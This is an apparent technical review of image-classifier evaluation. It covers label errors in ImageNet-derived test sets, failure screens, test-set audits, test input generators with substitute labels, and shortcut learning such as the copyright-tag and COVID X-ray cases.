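Beyer and colleagues found the same effect in pictures with several valid labels. A model that had not learned how the ImageNet team chose among those labels could do no better than choosing one at random. For the class "desktop computer", whose pictures usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, that would give an accuracy of about 30 per cent. Noisy Student, one of the best networks of the time, reached 71 per cent. Gains on ImageNet also carried over less to the new ReaL labels as models became more accurate. An extra point of ImageNet accuracy went with 0.86 extra points on the ReaL labels among the less accurate half of their models, but only 0.51 among the more accurate half.

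Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 networks and found that correcting or removing the label errors they had identified left the ranking on the full ImageNet validation set essentially unchanged. The ranking reversed only when they restricted the test to the 1,428 images for which crowd workers had agreed on a different label. On those images, NASNet fell from first place under the original labels to 29th under the corrected ones, and ResNet-18, a much smaller network, rose from last to first.

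They then simulated noisier test sets by removing correctly labelled images at random, which increased the share made up by the 1,428. When that share rose from 2.9 per cent, its level in the real benchmark, to about 9 per cent, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 in accuracy on corrected labels. The paper describes this as an increase of "just 6%", meaning six percentage points, but the share of errors had roughly tripled. The instability in the paper's title refers to what would happen in a test set with this higher share of errors.

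The set-up also explains part of the reversal. Each of the 1,428 images has an old label and a different new one, so a network that predicts the old label cannot match the new one. The researchers used a ResNet-50 to find the images and propose the new labels, which may favour networks that behave like that one.

Correcting the labels in real test sets has so far changed model rankings only a little. EffNetV2's fall of two places is typical, and the models it was ranked among scored within about a point of each other. A tester comparing two similar networks can probably ignore label errors if one leads by a wide margin. The errors are more likely to affect the ranking when the lead is one or two points and only one of the models was trained on labels from the same source as the test set.

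### Images that every classifier gets wrong

Once most classifiers score well on a test set, researchers often build a harder one from the images that models still get wrong. Guo calls this a failure screen. It assumes that these images are difficult, but strong classifiers will also keep failing on an image if its label is wrong.

In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues reviewed every mistake that a few top models made on a part of ImageNet with several accepted labels per image. Nearly half of the supposed mistakes were valid answers, while 40 per cent were obviously wrong to human reviewers. The researchers collected 68 of the worst real mistakes into a separate test set.

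Guo measured how the share of wrong labels grows as a screen gets stricter. The experiment used 103 publicly available classifiers, and the main analysis drew on 66 supervised networks trained on ImageNet's labels. Another 22 models match pictures to text without training on ImageNet's labels, and 14 were trained on much larger image collections before being fitted to ImageNet's classes. Guo ran each of the 66 networks on all 50,000 validation images and then simulated 482 screens. A mild screen keeps every image that one network gets wrong. Stricter screens keep an image only if several networks get it wrong, or if one network gets it wrong in several differently cropped views. Guo then looked up the remaining images in ReImageNet.

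| Images kept | Share of all images (%) | Wrong labels among them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 11.1 |
| One ResNet-50 is wrong | 23.5 | 28 |
| At least 50 of 66 networks are wrong | 11.5 | 42 |
| All 66 networks are wrong | 3.8 | 61 |

All 66 networks were marked wrong on 1,892 images. Of the 1,833 with a definite annotation, 61 per cent had a wrong label. Counting the labels of the unsure images as all right or all wrong gives 60 or 63 per cent, and using the ReaL labels gives 69 per cent. Another 26 per cent had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 204 images, or 11 per cent, were correctly labelled pictures of one object, the kind that someone building a hard test set wants.

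The arithmetic behind this is simple:

wrong share among kept images = wrong share overall × (share of mislabelled images kept ÷ share of all images kept)

The strictest screen keeps about 21 per cent of the mislabelled images but only 3.7 per cent of all images with a definite annotation. This raises the mislabelled share from 11.1 per cent to roughly 61 per cent (11.1 × 21 ÷ 3.7, allowing for rounding). A mislabelled image was about twelve times as likely to be kept as a correctly labelled one. A better network or a luckier crop may get a difficult picture right, but neither can make "pier" the correct label for a picture without one. The screen still removed nearly four in five mislabelled images, because at least one of the 66 networks predicted the incorrect label each had been given.

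Each time a screen kept half as many images, the share of wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.5. Guo fitted a curve to this pattern and used it to predict the results of screens built from the other 36 models, with an average error of 2.4 percentage points. The predictions were less accurate on ImageNetV2, a set of 10,000 images collected later by ImageNet's procedure, which people relabelled for *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024). By the new labels, 67 per cent of the images that all 66 networks get wrong are mislabelled, compared with the predicted 46 per cent.

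The published test set ImageNet-Hard consists of images that a model called CLIP got wrong in all 324 zoomed crops. Another 2,280 such images were removed because their labels were debatable, but 32 per cent of the remaining images from ImageNet still have no correct label among the accepted answers.

ImageNet-A is an exception. Its builders kept pictures from the web that a ResNet-50 misclassified in ten crops, and human annotators then selected clear pictures of single objects. Guo applied a similar rule, without the manual selection, to ImageNet validation images. The rule kept 2.3 per cent of them. For a share that small, the curve predicts that 60.4 per cent of the labels are wrong, but 24.1 per cent were. The main reason is that the network could answer only with one of the 200 classes in ImageNet-A. This removes confusions with the other 800 classes, which seem to be about as common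 for correctly labelled images as for mislabelled ones, so the rule keeps fewer images without selecting more strongly for wrong labels. With all 1,000 classes allowed, the rule kept 6.9 per cent of the images, and 28 per cent of those had wrong labels, within 4 points of the curve's prediction.

Even 24 per cent is well above the 6.5 per cent of wrong labels in those 200 classes before screening. In the released ImageNet-A, one annotator who saw no model predictions found a wrong label in 10 per cent of 140 pictures, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 16 per cent. The annotator marked another 60 pictures as unclear. Including them would give a rate of 7 per cent if all their labels were right and 37 per cent if all were wrong. The manual selection may have removed many of the errors, though the experiment did not test this.

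Guo's main result is based on images that people had relabelled twice, and it holds with both sets of new labels. Language-model agents designed and ran the experiments under Guo's direction. Guo had not released the code and data at publication, so other researchers cannot yet repeat the analysis exactly.

Some images are hard to classify even when their labels are correct. Guo took the 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 networks got wrong and kept the 444 that both relabellings confirm as showing only the labelled class. The 36 models not used in the screening averaged 22 per cent accuracy on the 5,735 images and 44 per cent on the 444. They average 79 per cent on the whole validation set, so the confirmed images are still difficult, but less so than the results on the unchecked set suggested.

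### How to audit a test set

An audit has four steps: select images, relabel them, settle the disagreements and rescore the classifiers. Suppose a tester wants to audit a large set of farm-animal photographs.

The tester can estimate how common label errors are by checking a random sample. If 44 of 400 randomly chosen photographs have a wrong label, the estimate is 11 per cent, give or take 3 points. To find more errors for the same effort, the tester can also check the photographs for which classifiers give the highest confidence to a different label. In the expert review by Northcutt and colleagues, flagged images were 2.6 times as likely to have a label problem as unflagged ones.

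Checking only flagged images biases the result in the classifiers' favor. The tester corrects labels that the classifiers rejected but misses the errors they have learned to repeat, so almost every correction raises their scores. ReaL has this weakness because its procedure kept 25,111 labels without human review when six models agreed with them. The tester should also check some images on which the classifiers and the label agree.

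Several people should then label each photograph without seeing the old label or each other's answers. They need definitions of all the classes they could confuse, and the option to answer "unclear" or "none of these". They also need enough time. In the 2021 study, crowd workers spent an average of 5 seconds on each image, and experts spent an average of 67.

When annotators disagree about a photograph, the tester can take a majority vote, have them discuss the case, or give more weight to the more reliable ones. A vote removes random slips but not a mistake that most annotators share. The experts in the 2021 study initially agreed on 77 per cent of the images and settled the rest together.

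The tester should report accuracy on both the original and the corrected labels, and should calculate the corrected figure twice, counting the photographs whose labels remain unresolved first as right and then as wrong. If the ranking of two classifiers depends on how the tester counts those photographs, the test does not show which classifier is more accurate.

### Limits of an audit

Relabelling replaces one set of human labels with another, made more carefully. The ReImageNet and ReaL labels often differ for individual images. Volkov and colleagues note that their annotators were not wildlife experts and all had a European background. If one of their class definitions is wrong, every picture in that class can be mislabelled as a result.

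Suggestions from models help annotators notice objects, but they may also influence the answer. In an earlier case study by the same group, annotators looked again at difficult images where GPT-4o's answer differed from theirs, and adopted or added its answer in about half the cases. Some of these were surely real oversights, but the study can't show how often annotators accepted a suggestion only because it seemed plausible. In ReImageNet's second pass, annotators see suggestions from multimodal models, the type of model that gains most from the new labels. A tester can reduce this risk by not scoring the models that made the suggestions. Guo checked whether suggesting labels gave models an advantage on ImageNet-Hard, where three classifiers had proposed alternative labels. Those three gained 9.6 points from the corrections, while other top models gained 8.7, so any advantage was probably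 small.

Models are not yet good enough to do the relabelling alone. Guo had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol judge labels and counted a label as wrong when both rejected it. On a random sample of ImageNet images, they caught 47 per cent of the wrong labels, and about a third of the labels they rejected were correct. On ImageNet-A they caught only one of the 14 errors the human annotator found.

Accepting any of several labels also makes the test easier. If a photograph shows a cow, a sheep and a dog, a classifier passes by naming any one of them, and nobody checks whether it would have recognised the other two. Guo scored the best classifier on the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard in two ways. Accepting the new labels as well as the old ones raised its accuracy from 62.5 to 70.5 per cent. Accepting only classes the annotators had found in the picture, and leaving out pictures with no listed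 class, raised it from 64.3 to 65.3 per cent. Most of the apparent improvement came from giving credit for new answers without withdrawing credit for wrong old ones.

This leniency also makes it harder to compare test sets. Classifiers score lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original validation set, and Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, asked how much of the gap comes from pictures with several valid labels. For 315 models, the gap was about 6 to 14 points on the single labels and 0 to 11 points when any valid label counted. They conclude that the gap is largely due to single-label testing. But they used ReaL labels for the older set and a different team's labels for the newer one. About 16 per cent of the pictures have several labels in the older set, compared with 48 per cent in the newer one. An earlier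 estimate they cite, from 1,000 pictures in each set, was 30.0 and 34.4 per cent. If the ImageNetV2 annotators were more willing to accept extra labels, its test became easier and part of the narrowing is an artefact of the labelling.

Cropping a picture around one object is one way to return to a single answer. Volkov and colleagues made 38,628 crops that each contain exactly one annotated object. EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91.4 per cent on full images to 77.8 per cent on the crops, and SigLIP2-g overtook it with 78.9 per cent. Cropping also removes some of the surrounding scene, so the lower scores do not come from stricter labels alone.

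## Giving altered and generated inputs an expected label

Testers also use software to make new inputs, often because ordinary test sets contain few examples of unusual conditions. Unlike the photographs in an audit, these inputs come without labels. SmartInside AI, a company that detects faults in photographs of power grids, adds artificial snow to pictures taken in South Korea to imitate Canadian weather. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025), a study done with the company, shows that some of the altered pictures are useless, such as a white-out in which even an expert could not find a fault.

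Most of these programs, called test input generators, start from an existing input, the seed, and change it until the classifier's prediction changes. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a review of 89 papers on one family of testing methods, describes correct labels as costly and laborious to obtain. Testers therefore copy the label of a similar input, compare the predictions of several models, or have an image generator produce an image of a chosen class and use that class as the expected label. With any of these substitutes, a test can pass a wrong prediction or fail a right one.

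### Copying the label of a nearby input

Ideally, a network would agree with human perception on every possible input. Nobody can ask people about every input, so Sun and colleagues adopt what they call a "pragmatic compromise". Given a finite set X of correctly labelled inputs, a new input x′ passes if X contains some x for which both of these hold:

‖x − x′‖ₚ ≤ b

network's label for x′ = network's label for x

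The first line is the distance condition. The tester chooses the limit b and the distance measure. L0 counts the changed pixels, L2 is the straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, L∞ with b = 0.1 lets every pixel change by up to a tenth of the range. Sun and colleagues say that the right b depends on the problem and that there is no consensus on the best distance measure.

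This is a metamorphic relation, since it requires the output to stay the same when the input changes slightly. It compares two predictions, so a network that classifies an image of a cow as "horse" passes if it also classifies a slightly darker copy as "horse". Generators usually avoid passing such errors by starting from seeds that the network classifies correctly, which makes the seed's label the expected label.

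Choosing b is harder. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 of its 784 pixels, and the networks they tested still classified it as a 3. To make such images, they found the most similar image of a different digit, after small shifts and rotations, and copied parts of the difference into the original. They counted an attempt as successful if more than 70 per cent of viewers agreed on a new label. With an L∞ limit of 0.3, 21 per cent of the automatic attempts succeeded. With a limit of 0.4, 37 per cent of the automatic attempts and 88 per cent of the handmade ones succeeded.

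One of the networks was mathematically guaranteed to keep the correct class for 87 per cent of the test digits under any change within the 0.4 limit. Its labels matched people's on 60 per cent of the digits altered automatically and 12 per cent of those altered by hand. With b = 0.4, the rule from Sun and colleagues would pass this network on every digit the guarantee covers, including those that people read differently after the change, and would fail a network that changed its answer to 5 when people did.

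A smaller limit avoids some of these errors, but then the test covers only tiny changes. Distance also doesn't reliably reflect whether people see a different object. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, but the bird was still visible after they added random noise of the same L2 size. They also prove that constructing a distance that always puts inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With such a distance, a program could label any input correctly by finding its nearest labelled example.

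### Comparing several models

A tester can do without a label by running several models on the same input and treating disagreement as a fault. If one self-driving system turns left where the others turn right, at least one of them is probably wrong. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2019) built the test generator *DeepXplore* on this idea.

DeepXplore starts with an unlabelled input that all the networks put in the same class, c. It picks one network at random and alters the input in small steps to increase this quantity:

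(sum of the other networks' probabilities for c) − λ × (chosen network's probability for c)

The weight λ controls how strongly the search pushes the chosen network away from c. Another term rewards inputs that activate neurons that earlier tests did not. For images, the tester can restrict the changes to brightness, or to small black rectangles that imitate dirt on a lens. The researchers tested 15 networks, three for each of five data sets, and found thousands of disagreements, which they count as erroneous behaviour. In one case, a driving network that had correctly turned left steered right into a guardrail when the image was slightly darker.

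Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, observed this method making both kinds of error. It passed some inputs because all the networks gave the same wrong answer, and it flagged several correct predictions as faults. They do not say how often each error occurred. For example, suppose networks A and B are each wrong on 10 of 100 photographs. On 6 of these they give the same wrong answer, and their other errors fall on different photographs. The comparison flags the 8 photographs where the networks disagree. A is right on 4 of those, and 6 of its 10 errors pass.

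Shared errors can be common, and they caused Guerriero's majority vote among three networks to greatly underestimate the error rate. Networks trained on similar data, or built by the same team, are especially likely to share mistakes. The comparison also doesn't show which network is faulty. If three networks all call a dim photograph of a horse "cow", the search may lead one of them to answer "horse", and that network then looks like the faulty one.

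### Asking a generator for a class

Image generators can draw a picture of a requested class, so the requested class can serve as the expected label. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, tested classifiers this way with two kinds of generator. A conditional generative adversarial network (GAN) makes a picture from a class and a list of random numbers. Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a picture that fits a written prompt. Small changes to the numbers or the noise give new pictures, supposedly of the same class, which don't have to resemble any existing photograph.

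If a tester asks an image generator for a horse and it produces a cow, the expected label is still "horse". The test then fails a classifier that correctly ranks "cow" first and passes one that wrongly ranks "horse" first.

Maryam and colleagues kept a first picture only if the classifier under test assigned it to the requested class. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, this left 87 of 100 diffusion pictures and 69 of 100 GAN pictures. Nobody checked whether the generator or the classifier was wrong about the rejected pictures, so the screen may have discarded real classifier failures. It would also have kept, with a wrong label, any picture on which both made the same mistake. Such shared mistakes are plausible because the researchers trained or fine-tuned the generators on the classifiers' own training data.

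The search then looks for a variation that the classifier gets "wrong". In each round it produces 25 variations and keeps the 10 with the lowest value of

softmax value of the expected class − highest softmax value of any other class

It combines and alters those to make the next round, and stops when the value falls below zero or after 250 rounds. For Stable Diffusion, the researchers also lowered the setting that controls how closely pictures follow the prompt from 3.5 to 1.4 at this stage. This makes the pictures more varied, but also more likely to stop matching the requested class.

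### How many generated inputs keep their label

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, asked people to check inputs from five test generators. They call an input valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. A photograph of a car is invalid for an animal classifier, even though the classifier will still name an animal. A valid input may no longer match its expected label, for example if a generator has turned a 5 into a readable 6.

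The researchers ran the generators on handwritten digits, photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet. The starting images always showed a 5 for the digit tasks and a pizza for ImageNet. Each generator produced 100 misclassified images for each digit task and 20 for ImageNet. Two people judged each image, with 220 people taking part in all, and the researchers excluded images when the two disagreed about validity. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the percentage of images that were valid, and the second is the percentage of valid images that kept their label.

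| Generator | What it alters | Handwritten digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| Sinvad | Input of a generative model | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | Early layers of a generative model | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | Outline of the digit | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | Not run |

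Most images were valid, but for house numbers only 38 per cent of the valid ones kept their label on average. Sinvad produced convincing house numbers, but people read a 5 in only 9 per cent of them. Under the copied label, all of Sinvad's images would count as classifier failures. The DeepXplore row also concerns copied labels, because Riccio and Tonella modified the tool to test a single network.

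The ImageNet percentages are rough because they come from only 20 pictures of pizza per generator, and the two judges agreed on only half of Sinvad's. They disagreed on 24 to 32 per cent of the house-number images, so the images excluded for disagreement were probably the hardest to read.

Maryam and colleagues repeated the human check with 364 people. These are their results for Stable Diffusion with the smaller of two step sizes:

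| Task | Misclassified images | Judged valid | Valid with expected label | Share of misclassified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 44 | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| House numbers | 66 | 26 | 15 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 78 | 47 | 29 | 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 86 | 79 | 39 | 45 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 71 | 70 | 65 | 92 |

Across the five tasks, people confirmed 154 of 345 apparent failures, or 45 per cent. The share varies so much that a tester can't use one task's share to estimate another's, or even use the share for pizzas to estimate the share for teddy bears.

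These shares describe misclassified images only, and probably understate how often generated images in general keep their label, because a search that stops when the prediction changes will also stop when the picture has really become something else. Guo's failure screens showed the same effect: most of the images that every network got wrong were mislabelled. With a perfect classifier, every mismatch would come from a wrong label or an invalid picture. In earlier work, Riccio and Tonella found that inputs generated to make a classifier fail were more likely to be invalid when the classifier was good.

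### Filtering the inputs automatically

Riccio and Tonella also tested two automatic filters, DAIV and SelfOracle. Each uses a network trained on the classifier's training images to compress an image and then reconstruct it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike the training images, so the filter rejects it.

The filters matched people's judgements on 78 per cent of the images but made systematic errors. They rejected about two thirds of DeepXplore's handwritten digits, most of which people could read, because the digits had specks on a background that is always black in the training data. On ImageNet they accepted every image, including Sinvad pictures that people found meaningless. They also don't check the label, so a clean 6 made from a 5 passes.

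Ghobari and colleagues compare each altered photograph with its original. Their tool, HiL-TV, calculates 13 measures of the difference between the two, and a small classifier learns from human examples which differences are acceptable. When the classifier's confidence in a verdict is too low, HiL-TV has a person judge a few of the remaining pairs, then retrains the classifier and tries again. Its average accuracy on the power-grid photographs and a public data set was 97 per cent, and the added human judgements improved average accuracy by 7.5 per cent. The method needs an original photograph, so it cannot check images generated from scratch.

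A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, could check such a picture by naming what it shows. But this again compares one model with another, and the two may share errors. The models that Guo used to judge labels missed about half of the wrong labels even on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Before using such a model as a filter, a tester should measure its accuracy against human labels on the same kind of generated pictures.

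### Checking mismatches before counting them

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) stresses the importance of human studies when an altered input's true label is ambiguous and no algorithm can infer it. A tester can estimate how many mismatches are real errors by having people label only a random sample of them.

People should label the sampled pictures as in an audit, without knowing the expected label or the prediction. If they see the expected class, the mismatch is a failure. If they see another class on the list, the tester should compare the prediction with that class, since the classifier may have been right or made a different mistake. Pictures that nobody can recognise should not count for or against the classifier.

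Suppose a generator produces 600 mismatches, and people find the expected class in 62 of a random sample of 100. The formula for the margin around an accuracy figure gives 9.5 points either side of 62 per cent, so between about 315 and 430 of the 600 mismatches are failures against the expected label. The tester should report the 62 per cent along with the number of mismatches, and give separate figures for each generator and class where the sample is large enough.

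The tester should also have people label a sample of the inputs that passed. If altering an image of a 3 turns it into a 5 and the network still answers 3, the prediction matches the expected label, so checking only the mismatches would miss the error.

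## How a correct prediction can rest on the wrong evidence

Even if every label in a test set is right, comparing predictions to labels cannot show which rule the classifier used to make a correct prediction, because different rules can give the same answers on the same photographs.

### Two rules with the same score

Suppose developers have equal numbers of photographs of cows and camels and want to tell the two animals apart. In these photographs, 95 per cent of the cows stand on grass and 95 per cent of the camels stand on sand. A rule that uses only the background, labelling grass "cow" and sand "camel", is correct for 95 per cent of the photographs. Another rule that uses only the animal, but makes random mistakes on 5 per cent of the photographs, has the same accuracy.

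Now swap the backgrounds, so that every animal on grass moves to sand and every animal on sand moves to grass:

| Rule | Score on original photographs (%) | Score with backgrounds swapped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the background | 95 | 5 |
| Uses the animal | 95 | 95 |

The original test gives no reason to prefer either rule, and comparing their predictions photograph by photograph doesn't help much. If their mistakes are independent, the rules disagree on about 95 of 1,000 photographs, and each is right on about half of those.

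A tester could tell the rules apart by sorting the photographs by background. On the 50 or so with an unusual background, the background rule is always wrong, while the animal rule is wrong two or three times. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy over groups of inputs defined by class and cue, builds on this idea. But someone first has to suspect that the classifier relies on the background, and then record the background of every photograph. The test also wouldn't work if all the cows stood on grass and all the camels on sand, because there would be no unusual photographs.

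The example also probably overstates the animal rule's accuracy, because animals are usually harder to recognise than grass. If the animal rule were right on only 90 per cent of the photographs, developers who picked the rule with the higher score would pick the background rule.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish underspecification from structural failure. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score about equally well on held-out data. One of those models may use the animal, but its test score won't distinguish it from the others. The failure is structural if a model that ignored the irrelevant cue would score lower on the test.

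### Why training favours easy cues

A network can learn a rule that its developers did not intend. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only in the top right or bottom left, and moons only in the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers changed the positions, because it had learned to use location instead of shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures, because the moons were smaller than the stars.

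The data are part of the explanation. Cows graze on grass, so ordinary photographs will link the two without anyone making a mistake. Geirhos and colleagues argue that collecting more photographs does not remove such links, since a larger collection usually has the same biases. They cite a network that labelled a green, hilly landscape with no animals as a "herd of grazing sheep".

A network learns to separate the classes in its training data, and any cue that does so will lower its training error. In its review of earlier work, *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) describes a tendency of deep networks to learn easier features instead of those that make up the object. Green at the bottom of a picture is a simpler pattern than the outline of a cow, which changes with the cow's pose and the camera angle.

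Once a network has learned the easy cue, it also has less reason to learn anything else. The usual training loss for a photograph is −log of the softmax value of the expected class. The photograph then pushes the score of that class up with this strength:

push = 1 − softmax value of the expected class

Before training, a cow-and-camel network gives each class a probability of about 0.5, so every photograph pushes with a strength of about 0.5. Suppose the network then learns the background and gives "cow" 0.95 on grass and 0.05 on sand. The 95 per cent of photographs with the usual background then push with a strength of 0.05, and the other 5 per cent with 0.95. The average push towards recognising the animal is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, less than a fifth of what it was. If every cow stood on grass and every camel on sand, the push would shrink towards zero as the network became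 more certain. This calculation leaves out much of what happens in a real network, which may learn both cues at once, but it shows why a nearly perfect shortcut can slow the network in learning a better cue.

Developers normally pick the held-out test set at random from the same collection of photographs as the training set, so about 95 per cent of its cows stand on grass too, and testing on it does not reveal the shortcut.

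Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that performs well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. A rule that identifies an animal from the background would therefore not count as a shortcut if it worked on every farm, even though it ignores the animal.

### Fifty networks with equal accuracy

D'Amour and colleagues tested whether underspecification happens in full-sized networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, a number that determines such things as the starting weights. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger image collection.

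They then tested all the copies on damaged versions of the ImageNet validation images and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives the copies' average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. The damaged images are at the highest of several severity levels.

| Test images | ResNet-50 (%) | BiT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
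| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied about twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on the ordinary images did little to predict its score on the damaged ones. Two copies with almost the same accuracy gave different answers for 16 per cent of images even on ordinary ImageNet. They disagreed on 51 per cent of ObjectNet images, compared with about 25 per cent of ImageNet images of the same classes.

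The pattern also appeared in medical networks. The researchers fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, again changing only the random starting weights. Their performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier also varied in accuracy on one skin type by more than chance would easily explain, though the researchers call that result exploratory.

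The experiment confirms that the argument about cows and camels applies to real training. Developers can follow the same procedure on the same data, get the same test score, and end up with networks that behave differently on other images. But random seeds do not explain most of the lost accuracy, because all 50 ResNet-50 copies did badly on pixelated images and the differences between them are small next to the fall from 76 to 20 per cent. The experiment also does not show what evidence any copy used.

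### Clever Hans and the horse photographs

Researchers often call a model that gives right answers for the wrong reasons a Clever Hans, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic at exhibitions in early twentieth-century Germany. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to small movements his trainer didn't know he was making. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans could not answer when he couldn't see a human face. Marking his answers right or wrong would not have revealed that he relied on these cues, because the answers were right.

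The best-known machine learning cases date from 2019 and 2020, and the models are old and small by today's standards. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older, non-neural design that summarises small local patterns.

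The two classifiers did almost equally well on horses. Their average precision, which measures how consistently a classifier ranks horse pictures above others, was 80.5 per cent for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6 per cent for the network. The researchers then used an attribution method to estimate how much each pixel had contributed to the horse score. The network's score came mainly from the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's often came from the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag.

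Editing the pictures confirmed that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. When the researchers removed the tag from a photograph of a horse, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, it classified the picture as a horse. Removing the tag made almost no difference to the neural network's output. The tag cannot account for all of the Fisher vector classifier's success, since most horse photographs did not have one. In other pictures, the classifier used the horse and rider, or the hurdles at riding events.

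The neural network also used a shortcut to recognise aeroplanes. It required square pictures, so the developers had padded other pictures by repeating the pixels at the border. In aeroplane photographs this often produced plain blue strips of sky, which the network used as evidence. Changing the padding strongly affected its output. The researchers had missed the shortcut when they looked through the attribution images by hand, and found it only after a program grouped similar ones.

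### Ink on skin and letters on X-rays

In medical images, a shortcut may come from doctors. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested whether the violet ink surgeons use to mark skin affected a melanoma classifier that was approved as a medical device in Europe. They used three sets of images, each showing 130 moles or similar lesions. The ink raised the classifier's melanoma scores and led to more false alarms on harmless moles, according to Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images* (2019), a medical news report on the study.

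D'Amour and colleagues use this case as an example of a structural failure. Doctors had drawn ink around lesions they thought were cancerous, and they may have used information that was not in the picture to make that judgement. The ink was therefore useful evidence in the collected images, and a classifier that ignored it could have scored lower on a held-out test. But a classifier meant to help doctors reach their judgement can't count on the ink already being there.

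Chest X-ray models for COVID-19 had a similar problem on a larger scale. Early in the pandemic, developers often took X-rays of COVID patients from one source and X-rays of other people from another, so any difference between the sources was also a difference between the classes. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a model to see what it had learned. Before filtering, their data included 408 X-rays of COVID patients, which other researchers had gathered from publications and websites, and 112,120 X-rays of people without COVID from a single American hospital.

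The network did well on held-out X-rays from these sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. The loss remained when the researchers tried simpler models and when they used a stricter definition of a positive case, which required a radiologist to have noted signs of COVID. A network trained on the Spanish X-rays, whose two classes came from the same region, also did much worse on the first collection.

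The researchers edited the X-rays to find out what the network was using. Technicians place a letter on an X-ray to mark the left or right side of the body, and the style of this letter differed between the sources. The researchers swapped the letters between a COVID patient's X-ray and a healthy patient's. The predicted odds of COVID rose about a millionfold for the healthy patient and fell to about 1/280 of their previous value for the COVID patient. Almost none of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the picture, where they tended to appear in the COVID images, also raised the predicted odds.

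DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of disease account for only a minority of the network's performance. They did not measure this share directly but inferred it from the lost performance and from evidence that some shortcuts carry over to new hospitals. For example, networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both collections, so a COVID model could use these cues in both. A good result at a new hospital would therefore not prove that the model had relied on signs of disease. Defining a shortcut as something that fails elsewhere would exclude such cues.

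A review one year into the pandemic found few models fit for clinical use, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason.

### Models trained without class labels

Many developers now start from a model already trained on a large collection of images without class labels. The model turns each image into a list of numbers, and similar images should get similar numbers. The developers then train a small classifier on those numbers. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) points out that a shortcut in the shared model can pass into every classifier built on it.

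They tested this with PubMedCLIP, a model for medical images, using X-rays from the same two kinds of source as DeGrave and colleagues: 2,597 from the American hospital and 535 from the collection of images from publications and the web. Unlike in the earlier set, the web collection included patients without COVID. The resulting classifier had an accuracy of 88.6 per cent, averaged over the two classes. It classified every hospital X-ray correctly, but in the web collection it misclassified 40 per cent of the patients without COVID as having it. An attribution method showed that PubMedCLIP treated COVID X-rays as similar partly because they had text on them.

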